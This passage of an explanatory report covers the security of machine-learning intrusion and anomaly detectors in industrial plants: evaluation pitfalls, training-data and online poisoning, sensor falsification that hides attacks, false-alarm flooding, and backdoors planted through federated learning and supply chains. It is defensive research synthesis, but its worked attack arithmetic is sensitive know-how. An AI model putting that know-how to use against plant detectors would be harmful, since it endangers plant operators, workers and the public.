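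Real detectors can raise many more false alarms. In the SWaT test, the local outlier factor wrongly flagged about 1.5% of normal readings, which by the same arithmetic would be nearly 1,300 a day. A plant could raise the threshold, but the detector would then miss more than 14% of attack readings.

Software can also group neighbouring flagged readings into one alarm, or wait for several suspicious readings in a row before raising one. This helps a lot with false alarms caused by brief noise, but less with those caused by a product change, which can make hundreds of successive readings look wrong. Waiting also always delays the response to a real attack.

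### How random splitting flatters a detector

Researchers usually train a detector on part of a dataset and test it on the rest. If they split the readings at random, the test becomes too easy, because a tank's level at 10:00:01 is almost the same as at 10:00:00. When 70% of readings are used for training, about 91% of the test readings come immediately before or after a training reading. A classifier can then do well by copying the label of the nearest training reading.

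Ozbek and colleagues acknowledge that their random split could separate neighbouring readings in this way, though they kept the autoencoder's data in time order. They trained their detectors only on normal data, so the random split's main effect was probably to make false alarms look rarer than they would be in use.

In *AquaSense-ICS* (2026), a study of water quality monitoring, the same type of classifier scored 0.976 after a random split and 0.341 when trained on earlier data and tested on later data. Leakage between neighbouring samples may not explain the whole drop. Conditions may also have changed between the two periods, and the later one may have contained a different mix of attacks.

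Random splitting can inflate some measures more than others. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) used network traffic from connected devices to compare random splitting with a split that kept each recording session whole. Random splitting raised recall by up to 14 percentage points, from about 80% to 94%, but the overall F1 score hardly changed because false alarms also increased. When the input included timestamps, the classifier scored over 99% with either method. It had apparently learned when the attacks in the dataset took place, which doesn't help predict future attacks.

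Splitting the data by time may not be enough either. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026) used a dataset in which each type of attack came from its own recording session. A detector could succeed by recognising the session instead of the attack, even if it was tested only on the later part of each session. The study therefore treats its detection scores as an upper limit.

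### Moving a detector to another plant

The harshest test is to train a detector on one network and use it on another without retraining. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (Hakim, Uddin and Anich, 2026) applies this test to four classifiers small enough to run on industrial devices. All four had an F1 score of about 0.97 on the network they were trained on, but scored between 0.18 and 0.28 on a second network and between 0.09 and 0.13 on a third, an industrial control testbed.

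On that third network, one of the classifiers still caught 98% of attacks, but only by flagging almost all traffic. Its precision was 7.2%, and attacks made up 7.3% of the traffic, so flagged traffic was no more likely to be an attack than traffic picked at random.

The classifiers had relied mostly on broad categories of network port, the number that directs a message to a particular program. In the training data, 40.5% of attack traffic had no destination port, compared with 0.42% and 0.09% in the other two networks. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the classifiers, because they could use only the few features that all three datasets shared, and the third lacked some of those. *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026) had a similar limitation. Its best classifier fell to 38% accuracy on a second dataset that shared only seven features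 with the first.

Retraining on data from the new network sometimes helped. With 14,805 labelled examples from that network, the score of one classifier that Hakim and colleagues tested rose from 0.17 to 0.64. Another did not improve with any amount of data they tried. The examples included attacks, so the new plant would need to obtain attack data to retrain in this way.

An anomaly detector avoids that last problem because it needs only normal data from the new plant, but its performance can still drop. Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tennessee Eastman*, trained and tested 30 methods on the simulated Tennessee Eastman process and then on data from a pilot distillation plant in Germany. The average F1 score was 0.859 on the simulator and 0.532 on the real plant, where no method scored above 0.718. The researchers attributed the drop to real sensors that were 5 to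 20 times noisier, faults that developed gradually, and controllers that hid the symptoms by compensating for the faults. The study tested process faults, not attacks, but these causes should matter for attacks too.

It is not clear which type of detector works best in a real plant. Hartung and colleagues found that the best neural networks beat the best simpler methods, with a mean F1 of 0.62 against 0.56. But at the sodium facility, Blakely found that classical statistical detectors did much better than neural ones. Hartung and colleagues tuned each method, while Blakely used one fixed configuration for each, which may explain part of the disagreement.

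Neither study covers a factory that often changes products. Hartung and colleagues removed start-ups and shutdowns from their data, and 96.4% of the segments in Blakely's record of the sodium facility were steady operation. Blakely expects that neural detectors could outperform other detectors in a plant that spends much of its time in transition, but did not test this.

A manufacturer can get a realistic false-positive rate by running a detector for a few months without acting on its alarms, if that period includes product changes and maintenance. The trial probably won't measure recall, because there may be no attacks to detect. To estimate recall, engineers would have to add artificial disturbances to recorded data, as Blakely did, and the result would apply only to the kinds of attack they thought of.

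## How can attackers weaken an intrusion detector, and what depends on the plant?

An intrusion detector protects a plant's other systems, which gives an attacker a reason to attack it first. Unlike a failed inspection model, which lets bad parts through, a failed detector does no immediate harm, but the next attack on anything it monitors may go unnoticed. The harm depends on that attack and on who else would notice it. If an operator looks into the monitored tank every hour, an attack the detector misses goes unnoticed for an hour at most, but at an unstaffed pumping station it could go unnoticed for days.

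Attackers can corrupt the data a detector learns from, falsify the data it monitors, or trigger so many false alarms that staff can't keep up.

### Attacks hidden in the training data

An anomaly detector learns from data that somebody has declared normal. In August 2026, Ozbek and colleagues tested what happens when some of those data are not normal. They contaminated the SWaT training data of their 11 detectors in three ways:

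- *Random injection* added randomly chosen attack readings and presented them as normal.
- *Similarity-targeted injection* added the attack readings closest to the average normal reading.
- *Feature noise* added small random errors to some of the normal readings.

The number of contaminated readings equaled 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the number in the clean training set. The researchers left the test data clean, along with the validation data they used to set alarm thresholds. They ran each test three times and averaged the scores. The last column of the table shows each detector's worst average across the 12 combinations of contamination method and amount.

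| Detector | What it measures | F1, clean training data | Attacks missed, clean training data | Lowest F1, contaminated training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | Error of a simple linear summary | 0.81 | 31% | 0.77 |
| Histogram method | How rare each sensor's value is | 0.77 | 34% | 0.76 |
| One-class support vector machine | Position relative to a boundary around normal data | 0.81 | 29% | 0.75 |
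| Isolation forest | How easily random splits separate a reading | 0.73 | 42% | 0.73 |
| Robust covariance | Distance from the centre of the data | 0.73 | 32% | 0.60 |
| Cluster method | Distance from groups of readings | 0.75 | 39% | 0.57 |
| Autoencoder, single readings | Reconstruction error | 0.87 | 20% | 0.57 |
| Autoencoder, sequences | Reconstruction error over 30 readings | 0.88 | 20% | 0.44 |
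| Local outlier factor | Isolation compared with 20 neighbours | 0.88 | 14% | 0.22 |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-nearest training reading | 0.85 | 23% | 0.20 |
| Angle-based method | Angles to 10 neighbours | 0.87 | 20% | 0.20 |

About 12% of the test readings came from attacks, so a detector that flagged every reading would score 0.22. The last three detectors scored no higher than that in their worst conditions. Each also missed more than about 70% of attacks in at least one condition.

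A small amount of contamination did serious damage. With 1% random injection, the F1 score fell from 0.88 to 0.40 for the local outlier factor, from 0.85 to 0.34 for nearest neighbours, and from 0.87 to 0.31 for the angle-based method. The sequence autoencoder, which had the best score on clean data, fell to 0.44. In a training set of about 277,000 normal readings, 1% is roughly 2,800 readings, or 46 minutes of attack data added to more than three days of normal operation. Such contamination could happen without a break-in, for example if an engineer accidentally exported the wrong dates from the historian.

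Similarity-targeted injection often did less harm than random injection at low levels, although it badly damaged the three neighbour-based detectors at 10%. Random injection adds a wider variety of attack readings, so it probably teaches a detector to accept more kinds of attack. Feature noise did little harm, but its typical size was only 15% of each sensor's normal variation, and a persistent error in one direction might do much more.

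### Why neighbour-based detectors lost most

The nearest-neighbour detector flags a reading if the fifth-closest training reading is far away. Five similar attack readings in the training data are therefore enough to make a new attack reading look normal, however many normal readings there are. The local outlier factor and the angle-based method also score a reading using a few neighbours.

Principal component analysis summarises the whole training set in a few patterns, which barely shift when 1% of the data comes from attacks. A histogram's bars also change little when a few thousand readings are added to hundreds of thousands. Each tree in the isolation forest used only 256 readings, so at 1% contamination two or three of them would come from attacks. The one-class support vector machine draws one boundary around most of the data and can leave a small share of readings outside.

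The test may exaggerate how fragile the neighbour-based detectors are. Ozbek and colleagues split the SWaT readings at random, so the injected readings and the test readings came from the same attacks, often minutes apart. In a plant, an attack hidden in old data would often differ from the next one. But an attacker who rehearsed an attack while the plant was recording training data would create much the same conditions as the test.

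The stable detectors were not especially good even without contamination. The isolation forest's performance did not drop when its training data was contaminated, but it missed 42% of attack readings with clean data. The choice of detector depends partly on how much a plant's operators trust its archive. By the table's figures, the local outlier factor has a higher average F1 than principal component analysis only if the chance of worst-case contamination is below about 10%.

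The results come from one testbed, and the researchers tuned some detectors much more thoroughly than others. They also injected the contamination at random rather than designing it to defeat a particular detector, so a targeted attack might succeed where theirs failed. Ozbek and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Rubinstein and others in which deliberate poisoning distorted detectors based on principal component analysis. The method's stability here is good evidence that it tolerates careless record-keeping, but only weakly suggests that it would withstand a skilled attacker.

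Clean validation data also made the test easier for the defender. Suppose a plant sets its threshold so that 99.9% of supposedly normal readings fall below it, but 1% of those readings come from attacks. If the attack readings have the highest anomaly scores, nine in ten fall below the threshold. This would happen with any of the 11 detectors, including the stable ones.

Supervised classifiers of network traffic can be fragile too. In *How can industrial protocols be protected, and ML-based IDS robustness tested?*, Kellerer, Sánchez and colleagues tested detectors for the S7 protocol, which Siemens controllers use. One classifier's score fell from 98.86 with clean data to 68.44 when 4% of the data were poisoned. A combination of that classifier and two other kinds of model fell about as much, from 98.38 to 68.28. The researchers do not specify which measure these scores use.

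### Detectors that keep learning

Ozbek and colleagues studied offline training, in which engineers build a detector from an archive before deploying it. To influence this training, an attacker needs access to the archive or a mistake by the engineers. Other detectors learn online, retraining regularly on new data from the plant to keep up with drift. An attacker can influence their training by falsifying a sensor's readings, without touching the archive.

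Online detectors usually have some protection, because a plant can exclude any data that raised an alarm from retraining. The attacker then has to move the detector's idea of normal gradually. A simple model shows what determines how long this takes. Suppose a detector accepts any reading within $\tau$ of the value it expects, and each retraining moves that expectation a share $a$ of the way towards the latest readings. To make it accept a reading that is $D$ away from normal, the attacker needs about

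$$n = \frac{D-\tau}{a\,\tau}$$

retrainings. If normal readings span a range of 1, and $D = 1$, $\tau = 0.2$ and $a = 0.5$, that is eight retrainings. It would take eight days at a plant that retrains nightly and eight years at one that retrains annually. Halving $\tau$ to 0.1 raises the number to 18, but it also makes false alarms more likely.

The main experiments on online poisoning are several years old. In *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020) gave a simulated attacker control of one sensor and full knowledge of the detector, an autoencoder that retrained online. They tried to make the detector accept seven attacks based on the SWaT data, such as a false water level that makes a tank overflow. With the simpler of their two methods, six attacks succeeded at every window length they tried. The seventh succeeded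 only when the window was two readings long.

Their results broadly match the simple model. With a lower threshold, the attacker needed more false data and often failed. The researchers usually set the threshold at 0.2, but on SWaT they could have set it as low as 0.05 without causing false alarms. Longer windows also helped. One attack needed one false sequence against a window of two readings but 15 against a window of 30, and the detector's ordinary F1 score fell by a few hundredths at most. On artificial data, running a short-window and a long-window detector together worked better still. For one attack, eight false sequences defeated the first detector alone and five defeated the second, but defeating both took 62.

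Earlier in 2020, Kravchik and Shabtai's *Can't Boil This Frog* had reached nearly the opposite conclusion, reporting that the same kind of detector resisted poisoning for all ten relevant SWaT attacks. Both papers used the same two general methods, so the difference probably comes from the details of the tests. In the later paper, the detector monitored only three or four signals for each attack, so it had little to compare a false reading with. A plant's detector might monitor dozens. Neither result reliably shows how easily an attacker could poison a particular plant's detector.

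The physical process can also make poisoning harder. In these tests, the controller received the same false readings as the detector. A controller that reads a tank level as too low will add water, so the poisoning may disturb the plant before the real attack begins. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) added a simulation of the Tennessee Eastman chemical plant and stressed how hard it is to poison a system that responds in this way. Ordinary changes, such as a new product or season, can also undo the poisoning because they give the detector fresh data to learn from.

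### How physical laws restrict an attacker

An attacker who leaves the training data alone can still falsify the readings that a detector monitors. Physical laws make this harder, because they connect the readings. In a tank with a constant cross-section, for example, the water level $L$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dL}{dt} = \frac{Q_{\text{in}} - Q_{\text{out}}}{A}$$

where $Q_{\text{in}}$ and $Q_{\text{out}}$ are the flows in and out and $A$ is the area of the water's surface. If the area is 2 m² and half a cubic metre more flows in than out each hour, the level rises by 25 cm an hour. An intruder who freezes the level reading creates a contradiction that grows by 25 cm an hour. To hide it, they also have to falsify a flow reading, which may then contradict the state of a pump. An intruder who controls every one of these signals can keep them all consistent.

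Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, tested a detector on a simulated water network with 43 signals. The detector caught 60% of the readings from an undisguised attack, but none when the attacker replaced all 43 signals with old recordings. When the attacker could replace fewer than about 95% of the signals, the recordings usually contradicted the remaining live readings and caused more alarms than the undisguised attack.

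The 95% figure is not a general rule. In another test on the same network, replacing only one controller's signals still lowered the detector's recall from 0.60 to 0.36. On WADI, a physical water distribution testbed, the equivalent test lowered recall only from 0.68 to 0.64. How much a partial replay hides therefore depends on which signals the attacker controls and how closely they are related to the other signals.

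Attackers who took the physical relationships into account did much better. On WADI, an attacker who knew the detector lowered its recall from 0.68 to 0.12 by falsifying readings from only four of 82 sensors. Erba and colleagues also tried five manipulations on the live testbed. The detector caught four of them at first, but none once the researchers falsified the sensor data to hide them. In this test, however, the researchers could falsify every signal.

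In *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems* (2019), Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues counted how many sensors an attacker would need to manipulate to hide an attack on SWaT. Against a detector that monitored 12 sensors, they hid 23 of the 24 attacks it had caught, manipulating 2.87 sensors on average. Against one that monitored 26 sensors and actuators, they hid 27 of 29, with an average of 3.74. The number depended on how widely an attack's effects spread. In the first test, attacks that raised alarms on six or more sensors took an average of 5.63 sensors to hide, and the others took 1.4.

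All three of Zizzo and colleagues' failures were caused by random sensor noise, which the attacker could not predict. Retraining also helped the defender. When they trained a new detector of the same design on the same kind of data, only 15 of the 27 disguises that had worked against the 26-signal detector still worked. Their attacker otherwise had large advantages, including full knowledge of the detector and an almost perfect model of the plant's behavior.

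The attacker could also send false data to the detector without affecting the controller. Zizzo and colleagues contrast this with a 2019 study by Kravchik and Shabtai in which the detector and controller received the same data. The attacker in that study had to mislead the controller and satisfy the detector with one set of readings, and found no effective way to do it. The path the data take may therefore matter as much as the detector's design. If the detector reads a copy of the data from the historian, an intruder on the historian's server could falsify the detector's data without changing the controller's. A detector with its own sensor connections, out of the intruder's reach, would be much harder to deceive.

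Recent studies confirm that physical laws alone do not make a detector safe. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* limited an attacker to reporting physically possible states of a simulated electricity grid, but the detector's F1 score fell from 0.97 to 0.33. When the attacker could exploit parts of the grid that had no meters, the detector's recall fell to 0.26. Training the detector on physically possible attacks raised recall to 0.53 but slightly reduced ordinary accuracy.

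The effect also varies between plants. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) tested an attack that keeps false readings consistent with relationships learned from normal data. With the same limit on the size of the changes, its effectiveness score was 91.2 on SWaT but 25.6 on WADI. WADI had been easy to deceive in the tests by Erba and colleagues, so the result depends on the attack and the detector as well as the plant. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026), which reviews recent work on such attacks, found no study that measured how much a strict conservation law limits what an attacker can do.

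### Blind spots and independent checks

A detector that compares measurements cannot detect a change that preserves the relationships it checks. For example, if it checks only that a pump's speed matches the flow through it, an intruder who controls both signals can lower them together, and the readings will look like those of a slower pump. A level sensor downstream would reveal the manipulation if the detector used it and the intruder could not tamper with it.

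*Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors* (Chebolu, Mallick et al., 2026) looked for such blind spots on a hydraulic test rig with 17 sensor channels. Separate models used the same data to judge the condition of a cooler, a valve, a pump and an accumulator, which stores fluid under pressure. The anomaly detector flagged 82.8% of random corruptions of a single channel, with a false-positive rate of about 3%. The study also examined combinations of one of the four tasks with one to four compromised channels. In 64.7% of these combinations, a small coordinated change could affect the task's result without changing the detector's output.

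The calculation applies only to small changes, so the 64.7% figure is not the share of attacks that would succeed. Larger changes might still cause an alarm. The figure also depended on how much the detector compared. A simpler version that made at most four comparisons was blind in at least 98.9% of cases, while one that used all 85 available features had no blind spots of this kind.

The danger also depended on how the plant used the data. The detector and the two compromised channels, one for temperature and one for vibration, were the same for the cooler and the accumulator, but the amount of evidence an attacker had to reveal to achieve a given effect differed more than 400-fold between them. A detector can therefore protect one decision well and another badly, even when both use the same sensors.

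Independent checks can remove blind spots. In a second test, on agricultural data, the researchers found six harmful blind spots among 31 combinations of data sources. Directly checking one source reduced the six to two, and checking another removed those two. This kind of analysis can help a plant that can afford only a few extra sensors decide where to put them. On the hydraulic rig, the researchers found a median of four real weaknesses in the first ten checks when they followed their ranking, compared with none when they checked in random order. A simpler ranking, based only on how strongly each channel affected the result, worked about as well.

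### Harmless traffic that triggers alarms

Ahsan and Liu (2026), in *Uncovering and Understanding FPR Manipulation Attack in Industrial IoT Networks*, tested whether an attacker could cause false alarms with harmless messages. They assumed that the attacker already controlled one device on an industrial network and that the traffic was unencrypted. The device sent valid messages containing ordinary sensor readings, with small changes that did not affect their meaning.

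The four tested detectors classified the original kind of message perfectly but misclassified between 80.19% and 100% of the 83,016 altered messages as attacks, often with high confidence. The attacker did not need to know how the detectors worked. But all four were trained on the same public dataset, so a detector trained on a plant's own traffic might react differently.

Retraining the detectors on the altered messages fixed the immediate problem but created others. One detector's overall accuracy fell only from 95% to 94%, but one retrained version caught no port scans, in which an intruder looks for open connections, down from 51% before retraining. The share of one type of database attack that it caught fell from 92% to 19%, although it became much better at recognising password attacks.

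Ahsan and Liu also simulated a security team that could investigate 120 alerts an hour and received between 115 and 119. The false alarms raised the total time genuine alerts spent waiting from 9.49 to 11.41 hours a day. This simulation assumed that between 1% and 20% of 50,000 devices were malicious, a much larger intrusion than the single device in the traffic test.

Queueing theory helps explain why staffing matters so much. If alerts arrive at random and each takes the same time $s$ to investigate, the average wait before somebody starts on an alert is

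$$W = \frac{\rho\, s}{2(1-\rho)}$$

where $\rho$ is the share of the team's capacity in use. The table applies this to a team that needs 30 seconds per alert and can therefore handle 120 an hour.

| Genuine alerts an hour | Average wait | Average wait with 12 false alarms an hour added |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 15 seconds | 23 seconds |
| 105 | 1 minute 45 seconds | Nearly 10 minutes |
| 115 | Nearly 6 minutes | The queue grows by 7 alerts every hour |

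The same 12 false alarms are a nuisance to the first team but disastrous for the third. The published totals also seem too low. At 117 alerts an hour, the formula gives an average wait of nearly ten minutes, or hundreds of hours a day across all alerts. The simulation is therefore better evidence that false alarms delay a busy team than of how long the delay would be.

If software groups all alerts from one device into a single case, a compromised sensor may take up a few minutes of an analyst's time instead of a whole shift.

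An automatic response can turn a false alarm into a stoppage. Suppose a plant's software disconnects a device for ten minutes after every alarm. An attacker who triggers six well-timed false alarms an hour could keep the device offline. The plant would lose some data if the device only records the temperature in a warehouse, but the attacker could stop production if a furnace cannot run without the device's readings. Requiring a person to approve each disconnection would prevent this, but it would also give a real intruder more time.

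### What is generic and what depends on the plant

| Subject | True of any learned detector | Depends on the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Process | False data that fit the patterns it has learned can hide an attack. | How closely physical laws connect the readings, how noisy the sensors are, and how the controller reacts to false data |
| Retraining | Attack data presented as normal can teach it to accept attacks. | Who can change the archive or the live readings, how often the plant retrains, and whether anyone reviews the new data first |
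| Sensor redundancy | It cannot notice a change that leaves everything it measures or compares the same. | How many signals one intruder can reach, and whether the detector has an independent measurement outside that reach |
| Alarm response | Harmless data can cause false alarms. | How much spare time the security team has, whether software groups related alerts, and whether an alarm can stop equipment automatically |

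## How does risk pass between companies in a value chain?

A plant can protect its own sensors, archive and detector and still run a model that somebody corrupted at another company. Most manufacturers buy their models or pay others to build them, so an attack may happen where the plant has no access. The company that suffers the loss is often not the one that could have prevented the attack.

The table shows the usual position for seven routes. A contract can shift the final bill, but usually only after the line has stopped.

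| Route | Who can prevent the attack | Who can see it | Who bears the loss first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsourced labelling | The labelling firm | The plant, if it rechecks a sample | The plant |
| Purchased or pretrained model | The model's developer | Often nobody until the model fails | The plant |
| Model built into a machine | The machine builder | The builder, if it collects data from its machines | The plant and its workers |
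| Remote maintenance and cloud training | The vendor and the plant, each at its own end | Whoever keeps and reads the connection logs | The plant, and perhaps the vendor's other customers |
| Shared process data | Whoever holds a copy | Often nobody, because copying leaves the original intact | The company that the data describe |
| Federated learning | The organiser | The organiser, if it can inspect contributions | Every participant |
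| Quality predictions sent to a customer | The supplier | The customer, if it still tests parts | The customer |

### Labels and purchased models

In *Understanding the Security Implications of the Machine-Learning Supply Chain*, Herpig (2020) counts all the data, tools, services, software and hardware needed to develop a model as part of that supply chain. Herpig also points out that a company storing data may not yet know that it will train a model on them. For example, a plant might keep ten years of readings to settle warranty claims, with weak controls on who can edit the readings, and then hand the archive to a model developer.

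A labelling firm has little to lose from a bad label, because it is paid for the batch and a crack that the model misses may turn up months later in somebody else's product. The plant using the model can recheck some labels, but it has much less chance of finding a backdoor in a pretrained model. The model's developer may not know about the backdoor either, if it came from another company's data.

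A plant can also acquire a model without deciding to use AI. CISA and its partners note that some OT devices now come with AI built in and may need an internet connection to work. A plant that buys a new pump controller may therefore get a model that its staff can't inspect or retrain, and an internet connection that could give attackers a new route into the network.

### Remote maintenance and cloud training

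The vendor and the plant each control one end of a remote maintenance connection. The vendor has to protect its technicians' accounts. The plant can keep the connection closed until somebody approves a session, and limit it to a single machine. If plants do neither, an intruder who steals one technician's password may be able to reach every customer that technician serves.

In cloud training, a plant sends data to a vendor and gets back a trained model. An intruder who can only read the data can steal it, but one who can change the returned model may affect the plant's machines. The plant can test each new model on examples it has never sent to the vendor. This should catch a model that has become generally worse, but probably not a backdoor.

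### What process data reveal

An oven's temperature log may contain most of a recipe. If the log shows 20 minutes at 120 °C, a rise of 2 °C a minute and then 90 minutes at 180 °C, a competitor who obtains it can copy the curing schedule without seeing the written recipe. Rescaling the readings before sharing them hides the temperatures but not the timings.

The same log helps an attacker who wants to do damage. It shows how noisy each sensor is, how fast readings normally change and perhaps how long operators take to react. The attacker can also replay old recordings from it to a detector, or use its data to train a substitute model to practise on, as in two of the attacks in earlier sections.

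The agencies consider engineering configuration data especially valuable to attackers. This data includes network diagrams, asset inventories, logic diagrams and descriptions of operating sequences. It stays useful for years because companies rarely rebuild a plant's control systems and can't easily change its piping.

### Quality predictions that a customer trusts

Suppose 1% of a supplier's parts are defective, and its inspection model misses 5% of those. Out of 100,000 parts, 50 defective ones reach the customer. If the customer's own test catches 90% of them, five remain. Now suppose an attack makes the model miss half of all defective parts, so 500 reach the customer. The customer's test would let 50 through, but if the customer had stopped testing because it trusted the model, all 500 would get through.

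The supplier may even have a motive to weaken the model, because rejected parts cost money. It could make the threshold slightly more lenient without any intruder, and to the customer the result would look exactly like an attack or drift.

Testing a sample of parts helps, but it can take several deliveries to find a bad one. If 0.5% of parts are bad, a customer who tests 100 parts from each delivery has about a 36% chance of finding a bad one in the first delivery and about a 90% chance over five. Finding one bad part is weak evidence of an attack, since the same 500 tests would find a bad part about a fifth of the time without one.

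### How federated learning works

Companies that don't want to share their data can still train a model together. In federated learning, each participant keeps its data and shares only what the model learned from them:

1. A coordinator sends the current model to all participants.
2. Each participant trains the model briefly on its own data.
3. Each sends back its update, meaning the changes that training made to the model's parameters.
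4. The coordinator averages the updates, applies the average to the shared model and starts another round.

If $w_t$ stands for the shared parameters in round $t$, and $u_i$ is the update from participant $i$ out of $n$, the new parameters are

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i$$

The bearing model has one parameter, its threshold of 5. Suppose five plants share it, and honest training gives updates of 0.1, 0.2, 0, 0.1 and 0.1. The average is 0.1, so the threshold moves to 5.1.

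Now suppose the fifth plant is hostile and tries to raise the threshold to 7, so that the model misses worn bearings at every plant. The average update must be 2, so the five updates must add up to 10. The other four add up to 0.4, so the hostile plant sends 9.6. Without knowing the other updates, it could send 10 and the threshold would be 7.08. Adding more honest plants doesn't help by itself, because a hostile plant can send a larger number.

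The coordinator could use the median of the updates instead of the average. The median of 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 9.6 is 0.1, so the attack fails. Or it could cap every update at 0.3, which would move the threshold only to 5.14. But the fifth plant may be honest and run heavier machines, whose healthy bearings vibrate more. Its large update would then be correct for its own machines, and both rules would discard most of it.

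### An experiment with ten oilfield sites

*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) distinguishes hostile participants who want to make the shared model worse from those who want to plant a backdoor in it. Aljumaily, Allami and colleagues tested both threats on a shared intrusion detector in *PVBRF-ID* (October 2026). They simulated ten oilfield sites by dividing about 223,000 records from a public dataset of industrial network traffic among them, giving each a different mix of normal traffic and 14 kinds of attack. The sites trained the detector together for 30 rounds, and the researchers repeated the experiment ten times.

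The main score was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for all 15 classes, which gives rare attacks the same weight as common ones. Training together raised the sites' score from 0.536 to 0.706, almost as high as the 0.716 of a model trained on all the data in one place. Most of the gain came from attacks that a single site rarely sees.

The table compares plain averaging with two more robust rules. The trimmed mean drops the three highest and three lowest values for each parameter before averaging. Multi-Krum keeps only the updates most similar to one another.

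| What the hostile sites do | Plain average | Trimmed mean | Multi-Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.706 | 0.690 | 0.690 |
| Two sites reverse their updates and multiply them by four | 0.091 | 0.650 | 0.686 |
| Two sites give every record a wrong label | 0.673 | 0.677 | 0.686 |
| Two sites plant a backdoor | 0.693 | 0.685 | 0.683 |
| Three sites send updates designed to cause errors | 0.046 | 0.597 | 0.693 |

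The collapse to 0.091 follows from arithmetic. If all honest updates were the same, two sites each sending −4 times that update would cancel the other eight, and the model would learn nothing.

Wrong labels did far less damage, because the hostile sites still trained normally and sent updates of normal size. Muallem, Kausar and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *BRFID*, with three participants and general network traffic. When one participant flipped 60% of its labels, its own accuracy fell from 99.96% to 84.33%, but the shared model remained stable. They combined the participants' decision trees instead of averaging parameters, so their result is weak evidence about plain averaging. Still, the greater danger seems to be a participant who tampers with the update itself, and a company that joins a federation can't tell from its own records whether another member is doing this.

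The backdoor result is the most worrying in the table because the scores hardly changed. With plain averaging, the detector classified 100% of the attack traffic containing the trigger as normal. The trimmed mean cut this to about 5%. Multi-Krum stopped the backdoor almost completely in five of the ten repetitions and not at all in the other five.

Robust aggregation rules also reject more updates from sites with unusual data. Multi-Krum accepted 93.5% of updates from the third of sites with the most typical data, but only 40.7% from the least typical third. The least typical sites see the rare attacks that the other sites most need to learn about.

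Federated learning also doesn't keep the data entirely private. Using only the updates, the researchers could estimate which kinds of traffic each site had, and their estimates had a 0.81 correlation with the truth. An organiser could therefore learn which attacks a competitor suffers. In a federation that shares an inspection model, updates might reveal which defects a factory produces most.

Aljumaily and colleagues propose splitting every update between two servers so that neither can read it alone. The servers jointly check the update's size and compare its direction with that of an update from a small trusted dataset. These checks kept the score at 0.696 against reversed updates, and one server's share revealed nothing about a site's traffic. But if the two servers colluded, they could see as much as they could without the split. The method also needed about 19 times as much communication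 as plain averaging, and backdoor attacks still succeeded every time.

The simulation probably makes federated learning look easier than it would be between real companies. The simulated sites had different mixes of attacks, but all their traffic came from one dataset, whereas real plants also have different equipment. The study also simulated some of the cryptography instead of building it. The attack on multi-Krum was not designed to defeat it, so its result of 0.693 may overstate its robustness.

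### One supplier's model in many plants

A model that one supplier sells to many plants has much the same weakness, even without federation. Suppose 40 plants each have a 1% chance per year of running a corrupted model. If each plant trains its own, two or more will have the problem in about 6% of years, and five or more will almost never have it at once. If they all use one supplier's model, and the supplier has a 1% chance per year of distributing a corrupted version, then about once a century all 40 will have the problem together.

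The average number of failures is the same in both cases. The risk to any single plant also looks the same, so a risk analysis that covers only one plant won't find the difference. The shared failure is worse because all 40 plants need the same technicians and replacement parts at the same time, and a customer who normally switches suppliers after a stoppage may have nobody to switch to.

The probability may not be equal in practice. A supplier can probably afford better security than a small factory, but an attacker also gains more by breaking into it. Anyone who can buy the machine may be able to study its model at leisure, which outsiders can't do with most privately trained models. Retraining each plant's copy on local data may help a little, as it did in the water treatment tests by Zizzo and colleagues.

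Suppliers can limit the damage by sending an update to a few plants first and letting customers return to the previous version. This works well against errors that appear within days, but a backdoor that waits for a trigger would go undetected.

### What the agencies ask of vendors and data owners

The guidance from CISA and its partners tells plant operators what to demand from OT vendors:

- contracts that state which AI features a product has
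- a software bill of materials (a list of the software components in a product) and information about where its models run
- a warning if the vendor finds signs that the AI can give bad advice or take a wrong action
- a policy on whether the vendor may train on the plant's data, and on where those data go
- operation on site, or at least without a constant internet connection
- conditions for switching AI features off, with the operator in control

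The bill of materials could be complete without naming the dataset behind a model, because CISA and its partners say that the minimum contents are the same for AI as for other software. The off switch may be the most useful item, because it works even when nobody understands what went wrong. It requires the plant to keep a working alternative, and the agencies also call for a way to return to conventional automation or manual control.

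Data owners should know where their training data are, control the storage and manage who can read or change the data. They should find out how vendors use the data, including from abroad, because a foreign government may be able to order a vendor to act against its customer's interests. The agencies also advise against sharing sensitive data with AI models, particularly externally hosted ones. A plant that pays for cloud training can't fully follow that advice, but it can leave out signals the model doesn't need.

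All of this is voluntary and depends on the buyer's bargaining power. A car maker can probably get these terms from a robot supplier, but a workshop buying one machine may have to accept the standard contract.

### What EU law requires

EU law makes some of these demands compulsory, mostly for companies that sell products and not for the factories that use them.

| Date | Law | What starts to apply |
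|---|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting of exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation | New safety rules for machines |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act | High-risk duties for listed uses, such as safety components in water or electricity supply |
| 11 December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act | The remaining duties, including secure design and updates |
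| 2 August 2028 | AI Act and Machinery Regulation | High-risk duties for AI in certain regulated products, and matching rules for machinery |

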